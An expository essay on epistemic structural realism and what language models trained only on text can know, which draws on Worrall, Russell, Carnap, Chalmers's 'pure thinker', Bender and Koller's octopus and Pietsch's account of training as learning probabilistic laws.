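# Epistemic Structural Realism and What Text-Trained Systems Can Know

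## Structural realism and text-trained systems

Epistemic structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories let us know the structure of the unobservable world, roughly the pattern of relations in it, but not the nature of the things that stand in those relations. On this view, physicists may know precisely how electrons act on one another and on instruments without knowing what an electron is. The philosopher John Worrall brought the position into current debate in 1989, taking it from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Bertrand Russell had defended a more sweeping version in 1912 and 1927.

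A language model trained only on text seems to be in a similar position. Its training data contain many sentences about lemons, Lyon and the colour red, but it has no direct contact with any of them. These sentences carry information about how things relate, for example, that lemons are sourer than oranges, that Lyon is south of Paris, and that red is more like orange than like green. Philosophers disagree about whether the sentences carry anything more, and about whether the pattern a model learns belongs to the world or only to the text. The comparison with structural realism needs care because structural realists use "structure" in a much thinner sense than the everyday one.

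### Why Worrall proposed it

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, including the parts about things nobody can observe. Their main argument is that theories about electrons and fields yield accurate predictions, which would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing like electrons or fields existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Hilary Putnam's version of this "no-miracles argument", that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The argument is strongest when a theory predicts something that nobody had noticed. In 1818 Siméon Poisson worked out that, if Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light were correct, a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a small disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the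 spot.

Fresnel's theory can also be used to argue against realism. Fresnel took light to be a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid filling all of space, and there is no such solid. Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that the history of science contains many successful theories that scientists later gave up and whose central terms turned out to refer to nothing. The theory of caloric, a fluid once used to explain heat, is another example. According to the pessimistic induction, our present theories do not differ in kind from those, so we should expect the same to happen to them. One version of the argument needs no induction, since even a single theory that posited a non-existent ether but made striking new predictions shows that a theory can succeed without its central terms referring to anything.

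Some realists, like Stathis Psillos, answer the pessimistic induction by arguing that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. Others doubt both the pessimistic induction and the no-miracles argument, because each draws a conclusion about how probable it is that successful theories are true without knowing what share of all theories, successful or not, are true. Worrall accepted that both arguments have force and looked for a position consistent with both. He found it by asking what had survived when physicists replaced Fresnel's theory with James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory.

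Fresnel had worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects and how much it lets through. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, one of the equations is, leaving out a minus sign that marks a reversal of the vibration:

R / I = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Here I is the amplitude of the incoming light and R that of the reflected light. The angle i is between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r is the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass. A ray that strikes ordinary glass at 30 degrees bends to about 19.5 degrees, and the equation gives a ratio of about 0.24. Brightness is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects just under 6 percent of this light.

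The very same equation follows from Maxwell's theory, with the same angles and the same 6 percent. The difference lies in what I and R measure. For Fresnel they were distances, namely how far the bits of ether swing from their resting places. In Maxwell's theory they are strengths of an oscillating electric field, and nothing material has to swing. (Maxwell himself still expected to find a mechanical ether underneath the fields. Physicists dropped it early in the twentieth century, and the equation survived that too.)

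Worrall concluded that Fresnel was completely wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. The correct structure explains why the theory predicted so well, which satisfies the no-miracles argument. Worrall also accepted the point of the pessimistic induction, that accounts of what things are tend not to last. Poincaré had reached the same conclusion decades earlier. He wrote that what physicists once called motion they now call electric current, but that these are names for images we put in place of real objects hidden from us, and that the equations capture the relations between those objects.

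How far does one case carry? Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, set the argument out in premises, which makes the weak points easier to find:

1. Only two elements of a theory survive a change of theory: its mathematical form, and the meaning of its terms for what we observe.
2. The mathematical form captures the structure of whatever the theory is about.
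3. An element that survives is probably true or nearly so.
4. An element that does not survive is probably false or nearly so.

Several critics of the first premise have pointed out that Fresnel's equations are unusual in surviving unaltered. More often an old equation comes back as a special case of a new one, as Newton's law of motion does in general relativity. Worrall grants this but thinks approximate survival is enough. Michael Redhead, who was sympathetic to structural realism, was less comfortable, because in quantum mechanics the order in which two quantities are multiplied can change the result, while in classical physics it never does. A change that deep makes it hard to say in what sense the structure has stayed the same.

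Psillos attacks the premise differently, arguing that more than structure survived. Fresnel's derivation relied on the conservation of energy, a minimal mechanical assumption and the geometry of the rays where two materials meet, and all three remain in Maxwell's theory. Votsis replies that these are structural too. The dispute is hard to settle without a definition of structure, and at first Poincaré and Worrall gave equations as examples instead of defining it.

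Equations cannot predict anything by themselves. Someone has to know that i is the angle of a ray and that a larger R means a brighter reflection. Worrall's position therefore leaves the observable terms of a theory with their ordinary meaning and restricts only what we may claim about the rest. It is much less obvious which terms, if any, could serve as the observable ones for a text-trained system.

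### Structure, isomorphism and the Ramsey sentence

Most of this literature takes its definition of structure from set theory. An abstract structure is a set of objects with some relations on them, and the definition leaves open what the objects and relations are. Frigg and Votsis give an example with three objects, a, b and c, and one relation that holds only from a to b, from b to c and from a to c. Three people of different heights have this structure if the relation is "taller than", and so do three books at different prices if it is "more expensive than".

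Two structures are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one matching of their objects under which corresponding relations hold in both or in neither. The people and the books are isomorphic because we can match the tallest person with the most expensive book, the middle person with the middle book, and the shortest person with the cheapest book. Under this matching, one person is taller than another exactly when the first person's book costs more than the second's. Other matchings fail, such as any that pairs the tallest person with the cheapest book, but isomorphism requires only one that works.

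Sometimes no matching between the objects in two domains preserves their relations. In rock, paper, scissors, the relation "beats" holds in three cases, just as "taller than" does among three people of different heights. But each object in the game beats exactly one other, whereas the tallest person is taller than both of the others and the shortest is taller than nobody. Saying that a domain has a given structure therefore tells us something about it, even when we have no idea what is in it.

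The meaning of the relation has been lost. In set theory, a relation is just the list of cases in which it holds, and relations with different meanings can share a list. W. V. Quine's standard example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to the same animals but mean different things. A list can rule out some meanings without determining which one is right. For example, planarian flatworms have a pharynx but no heart, so anyone who had the list of creatures with hearts could tell that it was not the list of creatures with a pharynx.

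Equations fit the same definition of a relation. The relation in Fresnel's equation is just the set of combinations of four numbers that satisfy it. Nothing in that set identifies a number as a distance moved by the ether or as the strength of a field, which is why the structure could carry over intact from the ether theory to the field theory.

Many structural realists use a device from the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey to turn any theory into a statement of its structure. The device removes every term for something unobservable. For example, it removes the term "electric charge" from the law that bodies with opposite electric charges attract each other.

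1. Write the law in logical notation, with P for "is positively charged", N for "is negatively charged" and A for "attract each other": ∀x∀y [(Px & Ny) → A(x, y)]. In words: for any x and y, if x is positively charged and y is negatively charged, then x and y attract each other.
2. Replace the three terms with variables: ∀x∀y [(Xx & Yy) → Z(x, y)]. This is now a form with three gaps in it, neither true nor false.
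3. Put "there are" in front, once for each variable: ∃X∃Y∃Z ∀x∀y [(Xx & Yy) → Z(x, y)].

The result is the law's Ramsey sentence, which no longer contains the terms for charge and attraction. It means that there are two properties and a relation such that anything with one of the properties stands in the relation to anything with the other.

This example had no terms for observable things, but a whole theory does, and its Ramsey sentence keeps them. Grover Maxwell, the philosopher who coined the name "structural realism" in the 1960s, used a case from radioactivity. If a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. The Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties such that, whenever something has both, the Geiger counter clicks. It replaces "radium" and "decays" with unnamed properties but keeps "clicks" with its usual meaning. The terms it keeps are the observational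 vocabulary, and they are the only ones that still refer to anything in particular.

A Ramsey sentence has all the observable consequences of the original theory, so it makes the same predictions. It follows from the theory, but the theory does not follow from it. It still requires unobservable things, though it can appear not to, because it is true only if there are properties that fit its description. It leaves open which properties those are. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can be organised to have any structure, so a claim about structure alone may amount to little more than a claim about how many things there are.

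### Versions of the view, and a misleading slogan

Everything so far has relied on a line between what we can observe and what we cannot, and structural realists draw it in different places. On what Frigg and Votsis call the direct version, observable things are those we can detect with our unaided senses, such as rabbits and thermometer readings. On this version, we can know these fully, but we know only the structure of unobservable things such as neutrinos, entropy and the spin of a particle. Worrall's argument from history goes with this version.

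On the indirect version, we have direct access only to our own perceptions. All our knowledge of the external world is therefore structural, including our knowledge of rabbits, tables and our own bodies as well as neutrinos. Russell reached this version from an account of how perception works, and Grover Maxwell followed him. It is the closer parallel to a text-trained system, which would seem to have direct access only to text.

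Both of these are claims about knowledge. Ontic structural realism is a claim about what exists. It holds that structure is all there is, or at least that structure is more basic than objects. Parts of Worrall's 1989 paper can be read either way. In one passage Worrall wrote that Newton had really discovered relationships between phenomena, which leaves the status of the related things unclear. James Ladyman separated the two readings in 1998 and argued for the ontic one. He argued partly that the epistemic reading does not help enough with the history of science, since a Ramsey sentence picks out exactly the same entities as the original theory, and later theories kept discarding those entities. His other reason came from quantum physics. Two electrons in the lowest orbit of an atom can share every property that either has, and the theory still gives them opposite spins without giving either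 one a definite spin. This makes it difficult to see them as two individuals with separate natures.

The phrase "relations without relata" began as a complaint about the idea that there are relations but no objects. Relata are the things that stand in a relation, and critics say that without objects there is nothing to be related, so talk of relations makes no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even many philosophers who sympathise with ontic structural realism object to its strongest form on this ground. Some defend a moderate form in which objects exist but have no properties apart from their relations to other objects.

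Even if the complaint is sound, it does not apply to the epistemic view. Epistemic structural realists think that the relata exist, and most think that the relata have natures of their own, though we cannot find out what those natures are.

A milder slogan for the epistemic view is that we know the relations but not the things related. Frigg and Votsis argue that this is misleading too, and the mistake matters more for language models than the other one does. Their example is that mercury is denser than iron. An ordinary realist thinks we know what being denser is, while a structural realist, if density counts as unobservable, thinks we know only the formal properties of the relation. We know that it is transitive (if it holds from a to b and from b to c, it holds from a to c) and that it never holds in both directions. "Taller than" and "more expensive than" also have these properties. For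 a property of single things, such as being positively charged, the only formal feature is how many things have it. We know only the objects' places in all these relations and that they are distinct from one another.

Not all epistemic structural realists go this far, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists milder versions. In one, we know properties and relations but not the individuals that have them. In another, we don't know the intrinsic properties either, but we still know how things relate. The strict reading follows, however, if "structure" means abstract structure. Suppose someone suggests that a language model knows that lemons are sourer than oranges without knowing what lemons are. Even this is more than the strict reading allows, because it requires knowing what "sourer than" means. A learner with only structural knowledge would know only that some relation with certain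 formal properties holds between two things.

On the ontic view, structure is all there is, so a learner who grasped all of it would have missed nothing.

### What a text-trained system is

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers train one. Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", it should give a high probability to "be". An algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over text that may run to trillions of words. To generate text, the trained model predicts a token, adds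 it to the end of the input and predicts again.

This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue a text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies to requests and on people's rankings of alternative answers.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system cannot know anything about the world because it merely predicts tokens. The inference ignores later training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They seem right that the training method does not rule out such knowledge, but this gives no reason to think that any particular model has learned about more than text. To establish that, one has to examine the trained system, including what goes on inside it.

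Researchers often do this by treating the internal states geometrically. Each layer of the network has a number of units, and each unit has a level of activity at any moment. If a layer had three units, with activities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, its state could be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. Real layers have thousands of units, so their states are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the layer's activation space. Researchers can measure distances and directions in this space, and these are often meaningful. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that words with similar meanings tend to produce nearby points. For example, "country", "town" and "city" might be close together, with "income", "payment" and "costs" in another group farther away. In an early model from 2013,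 researchers could subtract the point for "man" from the point for "king", add the point for "woman" and arrive roughly at the point for "queen".

A set of points with relations such as "closer than" is a structure in the sense defined above, and one can ask whether it matches a structure outside the model. Researchers have reported partial matches with the similarities among colours, the order of historical events and the positions of places on the map. Williams calls such a match a structural correspondence, meaning a way of assigning internal states to outside things that preserves a pattern of relations. The relations need not be of the same kind on both sides, so events that follow one another in time may correspond to points along a line. Williams also warns that such correspondences are easy to find, for much the same reason that worried Newman, and that finding one does not by itself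 show that the model represents anything.

Williams calls a model text-bound if its inputs, outputs and training data are all text, apart from human feedback. The leading models of 2026 no longer fit that description. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises the model's ability to read detailed images, and the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in operating a computer. When a system like these correctly answers a question about lemons, it is hard to tell how much of its knowledge came from sentences about lemons and how much from pictures of them. The text-only system is worth studying as a limiting case because everything it knows came from text.

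Results about the limiting case will not automatically carry over to models with cameras and tools. It is also not obvious that images supply whatever text leaves out. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) points out that an image file is just one more digital input, and that it is far from clear whether any sensory experience comes with it. The paper mainly discusses an imaginary being that can think but has never had any senses. Chalmers argues that such a being could still form hypotheses about the external world, and that these would be about structure, like the hypotheses science offers if structural realism is true.

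## The view that text conveys only structure

The being in Chalmers's paper is limited to structure because it has no senses. An older argument derives a similar limit from the nature of language, on the grounds that words can convey the relations between experiences from one mind to another, but not the experiences themselves. If that is right, a system that learns only from words can learn at most the structure of the world, however much text it reads.

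### The transmission argument

Poincaré arrived at this argument by asking how science can be objective when each scientist has only private sensations to go on. Frigg and Votsis quote his answer, that "nothing is objective which is not transmissible". He reasoned that we know we share a world with other people because we can compare notes by talking, so only what we can convey by talking is objective.

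Sensations fail this test. Suppose that cherries and poppies look to one person the way leaves look to her neighbour, and that leaves look to her the way cherries look to him. Both learned as children to call cherries red and leaves green, so they will agree about the colour of everything, and no conversation will reveal the difference. They can still establish that cherries and poppies look alike to each of them, which is a relation between sensations.

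Words convey even relations only in part. Frigg and Votsis give the example of two shades of green, one darker than the other. The experience of one shade being darker is as private as the shades themselves. On this argument, a speaker can convey only the relation's formal properties, such as transitivity.

Russell argued similarly in 1919 that if there is a world behind appearances with the same structure as appearances, then any statement with a communicable meaning is true of both or of neither, so words cannot capture how they differ. He compared our knowledge of nature to having a statement in a language whose grammar we know but whose vocabulary we do not. He was thinking of physics, but the comparison fits a text-only learner even better.

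Rudolf Carnap based a whole theory of science on structure in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), known as the *Aufbau*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Aufbau*, Carnap followed Poincaré in treating relations between sensations as objective, and credited Russell with the point that people can communicate only the structure of those relations. According to Friedman (1987), in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered*, Carnap thought that anything beyond logical form has to be taught by pointing at examples, and that pointing does not give two people the same meaning because each person's stream of experience is different.

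This seems to let language convey far too little. "Heavier than" has the same formal properties as "darker than", yet speakers can easily tell a listener which one they mean. Carnap replied that relations that look identical in isolation have different places in the structure of everything. Friedman illustrates this with the order of moments in time and the order of points on a line. Both are continuous orderings, but the line belongs to a three-dimensional space and time does not.

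Carnap also described a railway map that shows every station and line but no names. A reader can work out which station is which by starting with the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty where eight lines meet. If the reader counts the stations along each line to the next junction, hardly any two of the twenty will have the same eight numbers. If some do, the reader can compare how their neighbouring junctions connect to one another, and so on. Carnap accepted that if two points still came out the same after every scientific relation had been considered, science could not tell them apart.

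A large body of text is much like this map. "Heavier than" appears in passages about scales and lorries, and "darker than" in passages about paint, coffee and winter evenings, so a learner could tell the two apart without having lifted or seen anything. But Carnap's map reader could inspect the actual railway. A learner with only the map would know that exactly one junction has a certain pattern of lines around it, but would have no railway to compare it with.

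Frigg and Votsis set the whole argument out in premises:

1. All knowledge is ultimately based on perceptions.
2. Perceptions are made up of individual experiences and the relations between them.
3. Public knowledge about the external world is knowledge that language can transmit.
4. Language cannot transmit the content of an individual experience.
5. Language can transmit the formal properties of relations between experiences.

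The conclusion is that only those formal properties can be known publicly. Frigg and Votsis point out that this is a conditional claim, that if we have any public knowledge of the external world, it is structural. The claim that we do have such knowledge has to be added as a further premise.

They find the third premise less obvious than most of the others. It is plausible for science, where it should be possible to write results down in a textbook. It is less plausible for knowledge that people pass on by showing, such as how bread dough feels when it is ready. A baker's apprentices may all learn this, though no book could have taught it to them.

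### Reports from a room

Willard Quine made the argument more concrete in 1968, in a comment on a paper by Grover Maxwell. As Frigg and Votsis report it, we send a man into a room whose contents we do not know, and he tells us what he has seen, using any words he likes. Since he cannot communicate his perceptions and we have seen none of the contents ourselves, he conveys only their structure. If we had been in the room with him, he still could not convey his perceptions, but we could connect his descriptions with our own perceptions.

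Quine's conclusion looks wrong for ordinary listeners. If the man reports a blue cup on a wooden table, we know quite well what he has seen, because we have been in other rooms with other cups and tables and use those memories to fill in his report. The conclusion holds strictly only for a listener who has never been in any room, which is the position of a text-trained system. Such a system has a vast number of people's reports about many different rooms, but no perceptions to connect them with.

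The argument is stronger when restated for such a system. It no longer needs the doubtful third premise, because even if people also share knowledge by showing each other things, nobody has shown the system anything. We can replace that premise with one that is true by definition, namely that the system learned everything it knows about the world from text. If we keep the premises about what perceptions consist of and what words can carry, it follows that the system knows at most the structure of the world. For people, the conclusion covered only public knowledge and left each person with private experience as well. A text-trained system has no such experience, so the conclusion covers everything it knows about the world.

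The restated argument sets only an upper limit on what a model can know about the world. It leaves open whether a given model has learned anything about the world at all, just as the original argument leaves open whether we have any knowledge of the external world. A model could learn much less structure than its training text contains.

### Thinking without senses

The transmission argument concerns what a listener cannot get from words. Chalmers considers what sort of mind could exist without what words leave out, in a paper that began as a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023. He opposes a common argument that language models cannot think because they have no senses. That argument assumes that thinking requires having had, at some time, the capacity to sense. As a counterexample, Chalmers imagines a being that thinks but has never been able to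 sense. He calls it a pure thinker, and it has no mental imagery either.

Avicenna came close to this idea in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching. Avicenna held that this man would affirm his own existence, but not that of his limbs or anything outside him. Chalmers notes that the man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has working senses even though he isn't using them.

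Chalmers claims only that some kind of pure thinker is possible. He knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would very likely never develop thought. But we seem able to conceive of a pure thinker, such as a machine that only proves theorems about numbers, and he thinks we should accept what we can conceive as possible unless there is a reason not to. He considers several theories that might provide a reason, on which thought depends on sensory representations, the environment, tools, the body or action. He replies that each is plausible for some thoughts but not for all. The concept of red may be partly made of sensory representations, but this is much harder to believe of the concept of two.

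Chalmers himself says these arguments are quick, and many philosophers distrust any step from what we can conceive to what is possible. But in the part of the address most useful for the present question, he asks what a pure thinker could think about if there were one.

According to Chalmers, a thinker without senses could still think about quite a lot. It could do arithmetic. It could also think "I think, therefore I am", since the concepts of self, thought and inference do not seem to depend on the senses. It would have concepts such as object, property, cause, law, truth and reference, and could use them to think about the world outside itself. For example, it could think that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities related by certain laws. Without introspection, it could do little more than speculate about these ideas. If it could observe its own thoughts, it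 might have some evidence for them and could develop a small science of why its thoughts follow the patterns they do.

Other concepts would be partly or wholly unavailable to a pure thinker. It could not fully grasp red, painful or loud. It would not know how to ride a bicycle, and it would arguably lack full concepts of walking and dancing. It could understand space as modern physics describes it mathematically, but Chalmers suspects that part of our ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it. It could not think of an object as "that", as we do when we look at one. Arguably, it also could not think about Barack Obama or water, because it has no connection to either. At best it could think of whoever fits a certain description.

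This is why Chalmers calls pure thinkers "largely structuralist thinkers", at least about everything non-mental. He explains this with an account from his earlier work that divides the contents of thought into two tiers. In ordinary people, first-tier contents, such as those of colour and perceived space, come largely from acquaintance with experience. Second-tier contents are more abstract, including those of logic, mathematics and causation, and come largely from the role a concept plays in a person's thinking. Having the concept "and", for example, plausibly consists in drawing the right inferences with it. A pure thinker has the second tier but almost none of the first, except perhaps for concepts of consciousness and its own mental states.

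To learn from words that a relation is transitive, a listener must already understand "if", "and" and "all". Pointing cannot teach these words, and the transmission argument takes an understanding of them for granted. On Chalmers's account, the second tier can supply this understanding through the listener's own reasoning, without help from the senses. He also holds that second-tier thoughts are true or false of the world.

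However, "structure" now has a broader meaning than it did at first. The thought that there are three quantities related by certain laws looks like a Ramsey sentence, since it does not specify the quantities. But it still includes the concept of a law, which goes beyond abstract structure. This difference will matter for Newman's objection.

### Adding language

Unlike a pure thinker, a language model receives and produces text. Chalmers therefore describes a second imaginary being, the pure thinker/talker, which is a pure thinker that also understands and uses language. It receives words through a digital channel rather than through hearing or sight. That channel is a sense if any input from outside counts as one, but arguably not if a sense must involve rich experience or picture-like representation.

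Language gives this being far more information. If it receives the sentence "I am conscious", it can at least know that it has received those words. It can use patterns in many such inputs to form theories about the world that produces them. If testimony can give knowledge directly, it may also know that somebody else is conscious. It could learn mathematical results, scientific laws and many facts of history and social life in the same way, "at least when cast in broadly structural terms", as Chalmers puts it.

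It can also think about particular things that a pure thinker could only describe. If it reads that Obama is from Hawaii and became president in 2009, it can begin to use the name and think about Obama himself. Most people also acquired the concept by reading or hearing about him. It can come to think about water in the same way. Chalmers's explanation is that words have causal histories that lead back to the things they name, so a community of speakers can provide the connection that the thinker/talker lacks.

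This fits epistemic structural realism well enough, though it may seem to go beyond structure, because people can refer to something without knowing its nature. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O, and structural realists think we still talk about electrons without knowing their nature.

The thinker/talker still has sensory limits. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black and white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably. Part of her understanding is structural, and part comes from deferring to people who have seen red, much as someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms by relying on people who can. Mary acquires a new concept when she leaves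 the room and sees something red, but a thinker/talker never has that experience.

Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses would not by itself prevent a language model from thinking, but would limit what it could think. He does not assert that language models are thinker/talkers, or that they think at all. He leaves other arguments against machine thought, such as that thinking requires biology or consciousness, for separate treatment.

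Chalmers (2023) drew the same distinction two months later in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, his slides for a debate at New York University. He separated behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He thought that the models of the time might do the first but not the second, and that the further question of whether they really understand becomes, at some point, a question about words.

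### What the listener supplies

The view depends mainly on the premise that language cannot transmit the content of an experience. Yet people seem to do this when a friend tells us that she is sad or a good novelist makes us feel the cold. Frigg and Votsis answer that the friend communicates that she has a sad feeling, but not the particular experience she is having. They allow that words may help evoke similar experiences in a listener, though there is no good reason to think the two are identical.

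The writer's and the listener's experiences may not have to be identical. If a description of a cold morning brings the listener's experience reasonably close to the writer's, something about the content has got through, even if neither of them can check. But the description relies on the listener having been cold before. David Hume described a man who has seen every shade of blue except one, and thought that the man could imagine the missing shade if he saw the others laid out in order. A description of where the shade belongs might also let him imagine it, but the same words, with the same relations in them, would not let someone blind from birth do so.

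The listener's own experience therefore seems to supply what the speaker's words cannot convey. This supports the premise, but it also changes how we should describe what a text-trained system lacks. If Poincaré was right, the content of experience isn't in the words that people exchange with each other, so a system that reads those words gets everything from the page that a human reader gets. The system lacks the experience that the human reader brings to the page, although people often describe that content as lost when the world is put into words.

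A text-trained system may know no less than people do about the nature of things. On Russell's indirect version of structural realism, the qualities of our perceptions give us no reason to believe anything about the qualities of the objects that cause them. We know the sour taste of a lemon as part of our own experience, but we know the lemon itself only by its structure. A person who has tasted lemons and a system that has read about them are then equally ignorant of what lemons are in themselves, though the person knows something more about human experience. On the direct version, a lemon is an observable thing that people can know fully, so the system also lacks knowledge of the lemon.

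Digital photographs are a harder case for the premise. A digital photograph is a list of numbers that can be written out as text. Chalmers thinks a powerful language model might handle that text as well as an image model handles the original file. If text conveys only structure, it is hard to see how the image file could convey more.

Chalmers considers three responses: neither kind of model has sensory concepts; both do, at least when the text model is given images in written form; or only the image model does, because text and images play different roles inside it. He leaves the question open but leans towards the second answer. If that answer is right, the premise could still be true of ordinary prose, since a sentence about a sunset would not convey the writer's experience. But a text-trained system would not, in principle, be confined to structure, because reading certain kinds of text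 would be a sort of sensing.

Even if all human knowledge is based on perceptions, it also does not follow that words can carry only experiences and their formal relations. A name might carry a connection to the thing it names, a possibility that Chalmers allows for "Obama" and "water" but that the strict argument excludes.

### What the view predicts

The strict argument and Chalmers's account therefore make different predictions, even though both describe the learner as limited to structure. The table compares them for a text-trained system, assuming it can think at all.

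| Subject | Strict transmission argument | Chalmers's account |
|---|---|---|
| The colour red | Its place in a pattern of similarities, and which things share it | The same, plus a partial concept borrowed from people who have seen red |
| Causes | A relation with certain formal properties | What it is for one thing to cause another |
| Barack Obama | An object with a certain place in the pattern | Facts about Obama himself |
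| Space | A structure with three dimensions | The space of physics, but arguably not space as people perceive it |
| Riding a bicycle | The order of the steps involved | Some of the theory, but not the skill |

Chalmers's predictions are more believable. The strict argument implies that a system could read millions of explanations of why bridges collapse and not grasp that they are about causes. That would follow if understanding causation, like understanding sourness, required experiencing it, but the case for this is much weaker for causation than for taste.

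On either version, a text-trained system should be able to say that orange is more like red than like green, and experiments on colour have tested whether models learn such patterns. It should do just as well with subjects that have no sensory side, such as number theory. It is much harder to detect what the system lacks. Chalmers notes that if Mary reasoned perfectly, she could probably answer every question about red before she left her room. Seeing red would give her a new concept, but it might not let her answer any new questions. The same would hold for a model, so a perfect score on questions about colour would not show that it had the full concept of red.

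Comparing models with and without images does not easily settle the matter. Chalmers mentions that OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, on law school exams and similar tests. The version that could process images usually scored about the same as the text-only version, and any lead was small. He suggests that the small gains may have come from facts that were in the training images but not in the text. People don't write down most of what they can see in an ordinary kitchen, for example, and those facts could be purely structural.

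A fairer comparison would give both models the same information by writing out every training image as text for the text-only model. Chalmers expects that two sufficiently powerful models of similar design and size would then do about equally well on text tasks. That result would be consistent with both having only structure, both having more, or only one having concepts that made no difference to its answers.

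## The view that models learn only the structure of text

According to both the transmission argument and Chalmers's account, a text-trained system can learn the structure of the world. Some philosophers and linguists think even this claims too much. The system's data are strings of words, and the patterns in them are patterns in what people write. A model that completes "Lyon is south of" with "Paris" may have learned only about sentences. If so, comparing it with a physicist who knows the structure of the unobservable world is a mistake, because the model knows only the structure of text.

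### The octopus

The best-known argument for this view comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. What speakers convey concerns things outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!" Pretraining supplies only e, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn which i goes with it.

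They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in response to similar messages. A accepts the reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, A writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot give her a useful answer.

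The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction, and either could be true without the other. The claim is that form does not determine meaning, so the octopus does not know what "coconut" refers to and could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The prediction is that the octopus will fail when A asks about something new.

The prediction has done badly. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which suggested, among other things, punching the bear and running to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model, but within a few years models trained only on text could do such sums easily.

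Bender and Koller made this prediction because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. But a child who has learned the rules for column addition can add numbers she has never seen, even if she has no idea what they count. The octopus had also read only two people's chat, whereas a model's training text includes camping guides and reports of bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant. It may be irrelevant to meaning, but it does affect how well a system will answer new questions.

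The claim about meaning has not been refuted, partly because it is hard to test. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They admit that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their view. But they also suggest it could mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could say the same about any task that a model performs in text, so no success at such a task could refute the claim.

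Another of Bender and Koller's examples is easier to assess. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They argue that it would be absurd to expect the model to work out what a given program does, because the code does not include that information. Colleagues pointed out that the code does include unit tests, which specify what output a piece of code should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

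The concession is important, but it applies only partly to English. A program's inputs and outputs can be text, so both sides of the relation can appear in the training data. A recipe website may have comments from people whose cakes sank, which work a little like failed tests, but these comments only describe the cakes, which are never in the data themselves.

Even if form does not determine meaning, the octopus may know a good deal about how things on the islands are related. Bender and Koller themselves say that whatever it learned reflects what A and B meant. They would need a further argument to show that it learned only about messages.

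### Laws about strings

One such argument starts from what training rewards. The philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch gives a detailed account of this in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), although he does not draw the sceptical conclusion. He describes a language model as, in effect, a huge collection of probabilistic laws, each relating a string of tokens to the probabilities of the tokens that could come next.

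Pietsch compares a model learning these laws to a person in an unfamiliar room finding out which switch controls which light by flipping one switch at a time. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". In other sentences, "French" replaces "German" and the last word becomes "chien", or "cat" replaces "dog" and the last word becomes "Katze". When "token" replaces "word", the last word stays the same. A model that has learned which replacements matter makes fewer errors, so training favours it. Text from many different contexts contains enough variation for the model to learn this without anyone running an experiment.

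Pietsch also shows what the probabilities converge to. Suppose that in a certain context the training text continues with "sofa" in a proportion y of N cases, and with "couch" in the rest. If the model gives "sofa" the probability x, the usual measure of its error is:

L = −Ny ln x − N(1 − y) ln(1 − x)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives y/x = (1 − y)/(1 − x), which holds only when x = y. If writers chose "sofa" in 70 cases out of 100, the error is about 61.1 when x is 0.7, 69.3 when x is 0.5 and 76.5 when x is 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency with which people write "sofa", and facts about furniture affect the calculation only through what people wrote.

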